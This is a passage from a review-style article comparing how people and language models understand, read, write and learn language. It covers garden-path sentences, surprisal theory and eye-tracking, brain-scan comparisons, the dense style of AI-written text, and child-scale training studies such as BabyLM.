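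Some of the errors were serious. Gemini's long reply to one question was that it couldn't tell whether anyone had read to Franck, partly because it didn't know what John was reading, even though the text gives the answer. Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models have no real understanding of language. They add that 51 of the 400 people made no errors, whereas even GPT-4 made some, but so did the other 349 people.

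The answer key is less certain for the half of the questions whose expected answer is "no". The text about Steve, Molly and Donna doesn't mention anyone kissing Molly, but it doesn't rule it out. "No" is right only if whatever the text leaves out did not happen. Most people assume this in a quiz. When Mixtral replied to a similar question that the context didn't provide enough information, the team marked the reply wrong, although it was literally correct.

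### The same questions without rereading

In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) gave the same items to 120 new people. Half saw the text and question together, as in the original study, and half saw the question only after the text had disappeared. The journal version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), adds GPT-5.

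| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People who could reread, original study | 90% |
| People who could reread, new study | 85.2% |
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 (reasoning models) | 100% |

The scores of the two groups of people who could reread differ by five points. Rakshit and colleagues attribute this to two very easy attention checks in the original score ("The door is red. In this context, is the door red?"), which made up 5% of the trials. Dentella and colleagues say they left these checks out. Including them would have raised a score of 85.2% only to about 86%. Practice may explain more of the difference, because people in the original study saw every question three times.

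In 40% of the items, the question is about kissing, hugging or greeting, which people usually do to each other. People made more errors on these items in both studies, and so did Bard and Gemini. Goldberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2 gave to "Yes" and "No". The expected answer was more probable for every item, but by a smaller margin for these verbs. People and the weaker models therefore seem to have trouble with the same inference.

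Llama 2 scored perfectly when judged by its probabilities but 66% when judged by its answers. If it had always given the more probable of the two words after the same prompt, its answers would also have been perfect. The errors must come from some other difference between the tests, such as the prompt wording, random sampling or the longer answers.

Rakshit and colleagues also had 350 people check the marking of the models' 840 free-form answers. They counted a mark as mistaken if at least 80% of those who checked it disagreed. By that standard, 191 answers marked wrong were right and 54 marked right were wrong, a net gain of 16 percentage points for the models. One of the answers marked wrong was Falcon's "Yes, Andrew was laughed at by Molly in this context", where the expected answer was "yes".

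Rakshit and colleagues think models are best compared with people who could not reread, because listeners normally hear a sentence once, and readers go back only when they have failed to understand. But they accept that a model has the whole text available when it answers. For comprehension in the narrow sense, this makes people who could reread the better comparison, because someone who forgets which of five people kissed Andrew may still have understood the sentence. People who could reread did somewhat better than GPT-4 and clearly better than the other models of 2023, as Dentella and colleagues said, but the later reasoning models did better than people.

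The original team does not seem to have published a direct reply, but the same five researchers and a sixth made a broader case against ChatGPT in *Fundamental principles of linguistic structure are not represented by ChatGPT* (Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, 2025).

Rakshit and colleagues see little point in comparing stability. As with the grammaticality judgments, much of a model's instability comes from drawing its words at random. If the repeated questions come in one conversation, the model may also treat a repeat as a sign that its first answer was wrong. These are good reasons not to read instability as ignorance of English, but it still matters to anyone who relies on the answers. Even the best models have this weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of easy questions about texts and pictures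 right on a single try, but answered all four questions in a related set correctly four times running only 86% of the time.

### Did the man hunt the deer?

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" is a garden-path sentence, which is grammatical but at first leads readers to an interpretation that later words rule out. Readers take "the deer" as the object of "hunted". They slow down at "ran", which needs a subject, and many never quite give up their first interpretation.

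In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) put the same questions about garden-path sentences to people and to models from five families. Each participant saw one sentence, word by word at two words per second, and had five seconds to answer one question. People were right 95% of the time on simple questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" but only 37% of the time on questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?", where only "no" counted as correct.

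The team also reordered each sentence to remove the garden path, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". These are the scores on the harder question:

| Sentence | People, garden path | People, reordered | Gemma 2 9B, garden path | Gemma 2 9B, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods | 48% | 56% | 36% | 55% |
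| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly | 30% | 64% | 20% | 46% |

People got four out of five of the deer sentences wrong even when these were reordered so that the grammar couldn't mislead them. They presumably reasoned that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", so these low scores mostly reflect a sensible inference.

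The sentences about washing are a better test, because "The boy washed" means that he washed himself, so "no" is the only correct answer. The garden path cut both people's and Gemma's scores on these by more than half. The models also had to split each sentence into two, such as "The man hunted" and "The deer ran into the woods". Almost all of them were right more than 90% of the time on reordered sentences, and all did worse on garden paths. This task doesn't depend on how anyone marks a "yes", so at least some of the models' trouble is with sentence structure.

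The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%. Larger models also agreed more closely with people about which individual items were hard.

The same three researchers then tested seven structures in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. The first four rows are garden paths, and GPT-5 answered with low and with high reasoning effort:

| Example | Question | People | GPT-5, low | GPT-5, high |
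|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13% | 32% | 87% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | 19% | 45% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 30% | 45% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 42% | 65% | 94% |
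| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28% | 83% | 82% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 32% | 98% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 37% | 100% | 99% |

With little reasoning, GPT-5 was almost perfect on the last two structures, which strain human memory, but did poorly on most garden paths. The researchers suggest that garden paths differ because the reader has to discard a wrong interpretation. More reasoning removed most of the errors. Some reasonable answers are again marked wrong in the answer key. For example, a policeman who sees that the lights are off has probably looked at the lights.

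GPT-5 scored above human level on all seven structures, but that does not make it human-like. The researchers found that models reproduced the human performance gap between a difficult sentence and its easy version only within a certain range of ability. Weaker models failed on both versions, and stronger ones succeeded on both. On garden-path sentences, even quite strong models still showed the gap.

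### What is left of the wrong reading

The wrong reading also affects how people complete the next sentence. In 2006, van Gompel and colleagues had people read a garden-path sentence and then immediately finish an opening like "While the nurse washed". People gave the verb an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% when a comma in the earlier sentence had prevented the misreading.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, looked for the same effect in 24 open models by testing whether a garden-path sentence made a model more likely to treat "the baby" as the object in "While the nurse washed the baby". A missing comma could itself affect what follows, so Ding also used sentences with the comma, and sentences with a verb like "slept", which can't take an object. Subtracting the missing comma's effect with verbs like "slept" from its effect with verbs like "washed" leaves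 only the effect of having built the wrong reading.

The effect was positive in all 22 models given the main test. On average, it was 76% as large as the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer. It can't be compared directly with the human figures, because the way the models handle commas reverses the simple comparison that van Gompel and colleagues used.

Ding traced the effect to how transformers work. A transformer computes its hidden states for "the deer" before it reaches "ran" and doesn't revise them, so later words can still draw on states that represent the deer as the object. Replacing those states removed almost all of the effect in the two largest models tested for this, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The models' behaviour resembles people's, but this explanation is specific to transformers.

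### Swapped roles in brains and models

Brain scans allow a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's answers. In *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), James Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. The sentences were divided into six groups, and those within a group shared most of their words. One group started from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", and in some of its variants people or things swapped roles, as they would if the director brought the equipment to the cameraman.

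For every pair of sentences, the team measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were, and how similar a model's representations of the two sentences were. If brain and model encode meaning alike, the pairs that are similar in one should be similar in the other. The team also had 502 people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs with largely the same words, using the brain's language areas:

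| How the sentence is represented | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of its words, ignoring their order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between its parts | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate representation for each role, such as the one who acts | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than the brain data or the ratings did. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which differ in their words, transformers matched the language areas no better than the average of the words did. When other studies find a match between models and brains, the words alone may therefore produce it. For example, Lei, Ge and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Think like the Brain?* that as models improve, their layers correspond more closely to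 the brain's hierarchy of processing.

The brain correlations are all small, and the scans are an uncertain standard. People's similarity ratings barely correlated with the brain activity, less than the role-based representation did. If the scans don't match what people say the sentences mean, a model's failure to match the scans is weak evidence that it has the meaning wrong.

Fodor and colleagues claim that transformers don't build who did what to whom into a representation of the whole sentence as the brain does, not that they miss it altogether. When the team asked GPT-4 directly to rate the same pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's, higher than any representation in the table. The role-based representation, which matched the brain best, also used GPT-4 to work out the roles.

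## Performance: how people and models read and write

Some words, such as "ran" in the garden-path sentence about the man and the deer, take more effort to read than others. Researchers can measure how much readers slow down at these words and compare the slowdown with the probabilities a model assigns to them, without having to decide which answers to mark as right. They can also compare what people and models write.

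### Surprisal theory

John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008 argued that a word takes longer to read the less a reader expects it. In the theory's usual form, reading time rises in proportion to the word's surprisal:

reading time = a + b × surprisal

Here b is the number of milliseconds that each unit of surprisal adds to reading time, and a covers other influences, such as word length. Reading researchers often measure surprisal in bits, using base-2 logarithms, so each halving of a word's probability adds one bit.

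The theory applies to garden-path sentences too. "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation" is hard to read, but a comma after "changed" makes it easy. With invented numbers, the theory explains the difference like this:

1. Without the comma, most readers take "the file" as the thing the suspect changed. Suppose they give a probability of only 1 in 32 to the correct reading, in which "the file" begins a new clause.
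2. "Deserves" can come next only in the correct reading. Suppose its probability there is 1 in 64.
3. The overall probability of "deserves" is then 1 in 2,048, a surprisal of 11 bits.
4. With the comma, readers already know that a new clause has begun, so the probability is 1 in 64 and the surprisal is 6 bits.
5. Leaving out the comma therefore adds 5 bits. At 3 milliseconds per bit, "deserves" should take 15 milliseconds longer to read.

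Those 5 bits also measure how much readers have to revise their interpretation, since "deserves" raises the probability of the correct reading from 1 in 32 to certainty, which is five doublings. The theory predicts no extra difficulty from going back and repairing the sentence.

To test this, researchers need a probability for every word. They used to get these by asking people to fill in gaps, such as "I purchased a ___". But Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that comparing two unlikely words this way takes many millions of participants. Language models provide these probabilities for any text.

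### Eye movements in difficult sentences

Earlier tests found that models' surprisal predicted some slowing in garden-path sentences, but far less than readers showed. Most of these tests had people press a key to reveal each word, which combines several stages of reading into one reading time per word. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead showed people whole sentences and tracked their eyes, in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*.

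The team tested 424 native English speakers and kept the data of 368. It excluded the others for answering too many questions wrongly or blinking too often at the crucial words. Each person read 52 test sentences, drawn from six constructions and their controls, and 40 ordinary sentences from news, magazines and fiction.

| Construction | Difficult version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path, missing "who was" | The suspect sent the file deserves … | The suspect who was sent the file deserves … |
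| Garden path, missing comma | Because the suspect changed the file deserves … | Because the suspect changed, the file deserves … |
| Garden path, missing "that" | The suspect showed the file deserves … | The suspect showed that the file deserves … |
| Relative clause | The bus driver who the kids followed … | The bus driver who followed the kids … |
| Agreement error | … the schedules deserves … | … the schedules deserve … |
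| Clause about the more distant noun | … the chauffeur of the CEOs who is reckless … | … the chauffeur of the CEO who is reckless … |

When people read, their eyes rest on a word and then jump, usually forward but sometimes back. The team used four measures:

- **Forward reading time** is the time spent on a word before the eyes move on to a later one.
- **Regressions out** is how often the eyes jump back from the word instead.
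- **Regressive gaze duration** is the time spent on the word before such a jump back.
- **Regressive go-past time** adds all the rereading that follows, until the eyes get past the word.

For each model and measure, Timkey and colleagues used only the ordinary sentences to estimate how much the measure changes with each additional bit of surprisal. They then used that rate to predict the effect of the difficult sentences. If surprisal were the whole explanation, the same rate should work for both kinds of sentence.

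It worked well for forward reading. The table shows how much the garden paths added, averaged over the three constructions:

| Measure | People, at "deserves" | Closest model | People, at the next word | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reading time | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| Regressions out | 92% more | 8% more | 102% more | 21% more |
| Regressive go-past time | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

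Regressive gaze duration rose by 51 milliseconds in people and by at most 6 in the models' predictions. Results for relative clauses were similar. Forward reading time at "the" in "who the kids followed" rose by 17 milliseconds, close to the predicted 14. But people looked back from "kids" 154% more often than in the control, and the highest prediction was 24%. Surprisal underpredicted forward reading time once, at the word after "deserves" in the "who was" construction, where people took 33 milliseconds longer and the prediction was 11.

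### Why 409 estimates matter

When a few models fail to predict human reading, surprisal theory could still be right, because a model with probabilities closer to a reader's might succeed. Timkey and colleagues therefore used 409 sets of surprisal estimates from models including transformers, LSTMs, models that forget some of the preceding words, and networks that build syntactic trees as they process text. All the models underpredicted rereading. The largest standard transformer had 12 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's strongest models, but greater size is unlikely to help, because the larger models in the set predicted smaller garden-path effects.

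The team also calculated how much surprisal the theory would need to explain the human effect. The highest plausible rate for rereading was 12.4 milliseconds per bit. At that rate, even a cautious estimate of the effect, 419 milliseconds, would require a difference of about 34 bits between the garden path and its control. But the model with this rate gave no word in the test sentences more than 25 bits of surprisal, which would add only 310 milliseconds even if the word in the control had none.

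Surprisal alone can't account for these reading times, even if very unexpected words take disproportionately long to read. The team compared words with similar GPT-2 surprisal. For words between 12 and 15 bits, go-past time averaged 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences.

Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction explains how much effort reading takes when it goes smoothly, and that a separate process takes over when readers fail to fit a word into the sentence. They cite an earlier study that recorded brain activity and eye movements together. One brain response to odd sentence endings appeared whether or not readers looked back at earlier words, but another, which researchers link to detecting errors, was large only when they looked back.

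The evidence that models fail on rereading is much stronger than the evidence that they succeed on forward reading. The forward effects are small and uncertain, and the data were too noisy to show whether surprisal predicts which individual sentences are hardest. Some people who read straight on may also have missed the problem, which would make their reading times look like ordinary reading times.

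This gap matters when developers use one AI system to stand in for the people who will read another system's instructions. NSF's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, a summary by the US science agency that supported the research, warns that the stand-in may miss wording that would confuse a person, such as instructions that leave it unclear whether to drill before or after finding a wall stud.

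### Why better predictors fit readers worse

Even in ordinary text, a model that predicts the next word more accurately doesn't necessarily predict human reading times better. According to Oh and Linzen, early studies found that models with better next-word predictions also matched reading times better. From around 2022, studies of larger transformers found the opposite. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that the match was best after about two billion tokens of training, which is very little by current standards.

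The larger models might have memorised the test passages, many of which are online. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) checked this by first searching two large collections of training text for the passages. The passages came from five reading experiments and included newspaper editorials and chapters of an Agatha Christie novel. Most shared only short strings of words with the training text.

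They then trained three models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on text that never shared more than 11 tokens in a row with any of the passages. The larger models still matched reading times worse in all five experiments. When the team deliberately trained the models on the passages, the effect grew, so memorisation can exaggerate it but doesn't cause it.

A better explanation is that larger models are too good at predicting rare words and names. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) also cites earlier work in which larger models underestimated reading times for names and overestimated them for function words like "the".

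*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) suggests that reading times depend on simple statistics about short sequences of words, while large models learn much more complex ones. One sign of this is that a word's frequency helps to predict its reading time even after researchers control for its surprisal, which should already reflect frequency. Adding the frequencies of words and word pairs helps more when the model is better at predicting the next word.

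The mismatch appears in brain scans as well as reading times. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* tested 17 models on two sets of scans and found that surprisal from larger models predicted the data less well.

### Too much memory

Oh and Linzen argue that models have become "superhuman" predictors because their memory is better than people's in two ways. The first is long-term memory. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis Presley was born can't predict the last word of "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", but a large model can. English-speaking children hear or read at most about 100 million words by age 12, whereas Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models also remember much more of what they read, sometimes after seeing it only a few times.

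The second is short-term memory, because a transformer can still access even a minor character's name from thousands of words back. When a passage appears twice, models predict the second copy almost perfectly. People predict it much less well, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word. Transformers are also much less likely than people to be misled by the wrong noun, such as "table" in "The keys on the table is rusty".

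If memory is the problem, weakening it should make models match reading times better. There is some evidence that it does, when researchers make models favour recent words or let them see only a few. Oh and Linzen recommend training on less text and trying designs that forget earlier words, but say the evidence is preliminary. Most reading experiments use ordinary texts and don't record what readers already know. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by asking people about Elvis's birthplace and then timing them as they read the sentence.

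Memory explains the mismatch between people and models better in ordinary reading than in garden-path sentences. Timkey and colleagues, including Oh and Linzen, found little support for Oh and Linzen's suggestion that models underestimate how hard garden-path sentences are because they can keep several structures open at once. Networks that could follow only one structure at a time predicted rereading no better than networks that could follow 1,000, and models with poorer memory did no better either.

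Large models may also make more human-like predictions in their earlier layers. Normally, only a network's last layer produces word probabilities, but researchers can apply the same final step to an earlier layer. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) reports that, using the best layer of each model, larger models match human reading data better than smaller ones. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues, in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, found that early layers better match ordinary reading, while later layers better match the reading of difficult sentences. Choosing the layer that fits best gives larger models an advantage, since they have more layers to choose from. Timkey and colleagues doubt that this method would close the gap in rereading.

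### Dense writing

Models write fluently, but their style differs from that of most people. In 2025, Alex Reinhart and colleagues asked in PNAS, "Do LLMs write like humans?", and described a dense style that relies heavily on nouns. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for features that make text harder to read, according to earlier experiments:

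| Feature | Example from a model |
|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | one of the best genres you could pick |
| Verb made from a noun | So yes – calendar it. |
| Thing as the subject of a verb that needs a living one | The whole conversation is eating its own tail. |
| Stacked nouns | a horror movie soundtrack generator |
| Long link between words | The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still "deciding" teaches you … |
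| Rare word pair | verified red |

They collected text from nine leading models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and from five small open models. The text included 120 casual conversations, 45 coding sessions and 980 essays, though not every model produced all three kinds. Another model played the user in the conversations and coding sessions.

The comparison texts were film and television subtitles for the conversations, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly marked essays by American school students for the essays. All nine leading models used more rare word pairs than the students, and more things as subjects of verbs like "eat". Most also used longer links between words, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that".

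None of these comparisons is ideal. Subtitles are mostly scripted dialogue, and a teenager's essay is a low standard for dense prose. Clark and colleagues therefore also compared each sentence with a paraphrase made by translating it into Japanese and back. If a feature was rarer in the paraphrases, the model had chosen it even though a plainer wording was available. By this test, too, the leading models overused most of the features. But they used fewer relative clauses with "that", so they seem to prefer leaving the word out.

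Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so it would probably make a human writer's sentences plainer too. But the Llama models and two of the three Olmo models changed little, which suggests that the method doesn't account for the whole difference. The third Olmo model, a reasoning model, changed as much as the leading models.

The effects were also weaker in essays, where stacked nouns became significantly rarer after translation in only two models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, so the trend can reverse. Most importantly, although each feature makes sentences harder to read in experiments, the study did not test whether people took longer to read the models' text or misunderstood it.

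### Stories from pictures

Differences also appear in how models organise a whole text. In Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues (2026), *Humans vs Vision-Language Models*, people and five models wrote stories about the same 60 sequences of film images. The team scored each story on five measures:

- how far it keeps returning to a few people and things
- how varied the links between its parts are (cause, contrast, time and so on)
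- how often the topic changes
- how consistently characters reappear
- how closely its mentions of characters match the pictures

They averaged these into a coherence score. Some of the stories came from a short set of instructions and others from a longer one that asked for a coherent story worth telling. These are the scores for the 54 sequences that the team could compare under both:

| Writer | Short instructions | Long instructions |
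|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| InternVL3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32 | 0.38 |

With the short instructions, about 14% of the links between the parts of people's stories were causal, compared with at most 2% in any model's. The models mostly reported one event after another and kept closer to the pictures than people did. GPT-4o scored clearly higher than people on matching characters to images. The earlier study *Coreference as an indicator of context scope in multimodal narrative* also found that people switch between characters in more varied ways than models do.

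The score is better as a measure of how the stories differ than of how good they are. Frequent changes of topic raise it, though some readers would call them incoherent, and no readers rated the stories. Length may also affect the score. With the short instructions, people wrote 76 words on average and the models 177, and a short story has less room to introduce new people and things. When people wrote longer stories, their score for returning to the same few people and things fell from 0.79 to 0.69, close to GPT-4o's 0.66.

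The second finding, that human stories are less predictable than the models', is clearer. Ilinykh and colleagues used three of the models to measure the perplexity of every story, which is higher when the words are harder to predict. With the short instructions, and perplexity measured by Qwen3-VL, people's stories averaged 13.6 and the models' between 3.1 and 4.3. Human stories also had higher perplexity when measured with the other two models. Some of the human stories were already public and may have been in the models' training text, which should have made them easier to predict.

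Lappin suggests that these results may support the intuition that human writing is more original and reflects deeper understanding. They fit the claim about originality better than the claim about understanding. A text can be unpredictable because its writer has an original idea or wanders off the point, and perplexity doesn't distinguish the two.

### Pressure to be brief

Clark and colleagues suspect that dense writing comes from training models on mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers regardless of how readable they are. If models are also penalised for producing more text, they may learn to pack more into fewer words. The researchers couldn't retrain a leading model to test this, so they used a small one, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters.

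The model had to turn a structured description of an event into an English sentence. It earned a reward for a correct sentence and lost a little for each token. For many events there were two correct sentences, one of them a token shorter:

- She knew the answer was wrong.
- She knew that the answer was wrong.

Without a token penalty, different training runs produced different habits. With even a small penalty, the model chose the shorter version more than 98% of the time in both kinds of sentence where "that" is optional. It also began to drop "that" in phrases not used in this training, such as "was sure that the door was locked". Of four other choices between a longer and a shorter wording, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof". A second penalty, for departing from the original model's probabilities, weakened all these changes.

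The experiment shows that such pressure can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that this explains the style of the leading models. Training on human ratings tends to reward longer answers, so any such pressure on those models would have to come from other parts of their training.

People sometimes keep "that" and sometimes omit it. They tend to keep it when the words after it are hard to predict, which spreads the surprisal over more words and may make the sentence easier to follow. Leaving it out always increased the trained model's reward, which did not depend on how easy the sentence was to read. As the model got better at expressing the same events correctly in fewer tokens, its English became less like a person's.

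## Learning: how much data models need, and the languages that have little

People and language models both learn language from examples. Data efficiency is how well a learner does with a given amount of input. If two learners get the same score on a test, the one that needed fewer words is more data-efficient.

Nobody knows exactly how many words children hear. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* cites three estimates of the total by the age of five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, which are not the same as words. If an English word averages about 1.3 tokens, the comparison works out like this:

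1. 15 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ≈ 11.5 trillion words
2. 11.5 trillion ÷ 60 million ≈ 190,000 times what a five-year-old has heard, on the highest estimate
3. 11.5 trillion ÷ 6 million ≈ 1.9 million times, on the lowest

A child who heard 12 million words a year would need almost a million years to hear that much. Oh and Linzen's ratio of 150,000 is lower because they compared Llama 3 with a 12-year-old. They also counted each token as a word, and at 1.3 tokens per word their ratio would be about 115,000.

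These ratios show how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needs to learn grammar. Much of that text teaches facts, programming and other languages. To find out how much grammar a model can learn from the number of words a child encounters, researchers have to train one on that amount.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Linguists care about the answer because of an argument that Chomsky made famous, the poverty of the stimulus. Here it is with the example of yes-or-no questions:

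1. A learner has to choose the right rule from several that fit the same examples. A child might conclude that questions move the main clause's auxiliary to the front, or that they move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
2. The examples a child hears don't settle the choice. "Is the boy happy?" fits both rules. Only questions like "Will the boy who is crying go outside?" tell them apart, and these are rare. Adults also seldom explain which questions are ungrammatical.
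3. Children find the right rule anyway.
4. It is hard to see how a learner with only general learning abilities could do this from the same examples.
5. Children must therefore be born with expectations about language that steer them to the right rule.

In 2002, Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that fewer than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to children distinguish the two rules. In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children under about four and a half formed such questions correctly 38% of the time, and older children, up to almost six, did so 80% of the time.

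Opponents of the argument reply that the input is richer than it looks, because other sentences provide indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald's small models are an example of how this could work, since they accepted phrases like "a beautiful five days" after learning only from related phrases.

A language model can test whether general learning abilities are enough to learn grammar, because nobody gives it grammatical rules. If a model learns the right rule from as many words as a child hears, then that much input is enough for a general learner to learn the rule. Success after trillions of words doesn't show this. Failure proves little, since children may have other general abilities that the model lacks, such as working out what a speaker means from the situation. No model can show what children are born with.

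### Islands and their exceptions

In 2023, Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy found, using surprisal tests, that neural networks had learned the link between a filler and its gap, along with several kinds of island that block it. They concluded that learners don't need innate knowledge of these restrictions.

Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied in 2024 that a learner who has mastered such links must also know when a gap inside an island is acceptable. They tested neural networks on the two exceptions, parasitic gaps and matching gaps in clauses joined by "and". Some of the networks had trained on about 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. These networks did hardly better than chance, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), a review of research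 that uses language models to study how children learn grammar.

When Lan and colleagues added artificial examples of both exceptions to the training text, one of the networks improved considerably. They tentatively took this as support for the poverty of the stimulus, because the network could learn the pattern but ordinary text seemed to contain too little evidence of it. That inference holds for the network they used, but another general learner might extract more from the same text. The training text was also 10 million words, which is near the bottom of the estimates of what a five-year-old has heard. In Johnsen's study, GPT-4 rated parasitic gaps almost perfectly, but this doesn't refute Lan and colleagues because GPT-4 had seen vastly more text than any child.

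### Four test cases at a child's scale

Xiulin Yang and three co-authors, including Wilcox, tested four standard examples from this debate together in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They assembled training texts of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three-quarters transcribed speech and subtitles. They removed the sentences that directly show the right rule and trained small models with GPT-2's design on the rest. They also trained models on 100 million words, more than a young child hears, without removing those sentences.

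The models had to choose between the two sentences in each of 4,500 minimal pairs. The last column gives the score of a 5-gram model, which can't represent sentence structure.

| Ungrammatical example | 10 million words | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 itself (40 gigabytes of text) | 5-gram model, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% | 56.9% |
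| Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 61.4% |
| The boy said the girl likes himself. | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% | 43.1% |
| Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% | 74.6% |

The team concludes that transformers can learn something about all four from as few as 10 million words without direct evidence, since each score in that column is reliably above 50%. This is convincing for islands, and for reflexive pronouns at 50 million words, where the transformers clearly beat the 5-gram model, but not for questions. The 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformers on questions, so the transformers' small lead over chance needn't reflect a rule about structure. Most of the success with "wanna" could also come from short word sequences. GPT-2 itself probably did badly on "wanna" because the word is rare in written text.

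Children learn faster than the models. In earlier experiments, children's accuracy with reflexive pronouns rose from 57.5% at about age four to 89.4% at six, whereas the models reached only 73.1% after 100 million words. The comparison is rough, because the children acted out sentences or produced their own, while the models chose between two sentences. The test pairs seem sound, since GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on all nine types.

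More direct evidence did not consistently help. When the team put the removed sentences back at their natural rate, the models trained on 50 million words scored 54.1% on questions, compared with 53.8% without them, and did worse on reflexive pronouns and "wanna".

The team also tried three ways of giving a model a head start before or during its 10 million words:

- **Practice with nesting.** The model first trained on an artificial language of nested brackets.
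- **Syntax trees.** The training pushed the model to link words that are close together in the sentence's tree.
- **A growing memory.** The model at first favoured recent words, as a young child with a short memory might, and this preference faded during training.

The syntax trees helped most on general tests like BLiMP, and also helped with questions and reflexive pronouns, but not with islands. Combining nesting practice with growing memory helped with islands. None of these methods made the model learn consistently like a child. This is a problem for both sides, since general learning fell short and so did one version of built-in syntax, though other versions might do better.

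### The BabyLM challenge

The largest effort to train models on about as many words as a child encounters is the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. Competitors train a model on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Since the third round, models may go through the training text no more than ten times. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules do not limit computation.

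Bazin and colleagues compared winning models with ordinary ones on BLiMP:

| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2 design | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million words | 86% |
| Individual people | | 88.6% |

On BLiMP, GPT-BERT scores close to the average individual, but about ten points below the 96.4% people reached by majority vote. The 2025 winners did not beat it. Larger models do better, at least when researchers ask them directly. GPT-4o scored above 90% on 47 of BLiMP's 67 sets in the test by Scheinberg and colleagues.

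The result is impressive for so little text, but GPT-BERT did not learn under a child's conditions. Only a third of its text came from the official collection. Another third came from educational web pages, and the rest from Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages written by a much larger language model. Only about 19% of the text was transcribed speech. Repetition also gives a model an advantage, because ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of reading. The organisers of the early rounds defended repetition by arguing that people can return to memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers never justified this assumption about children.

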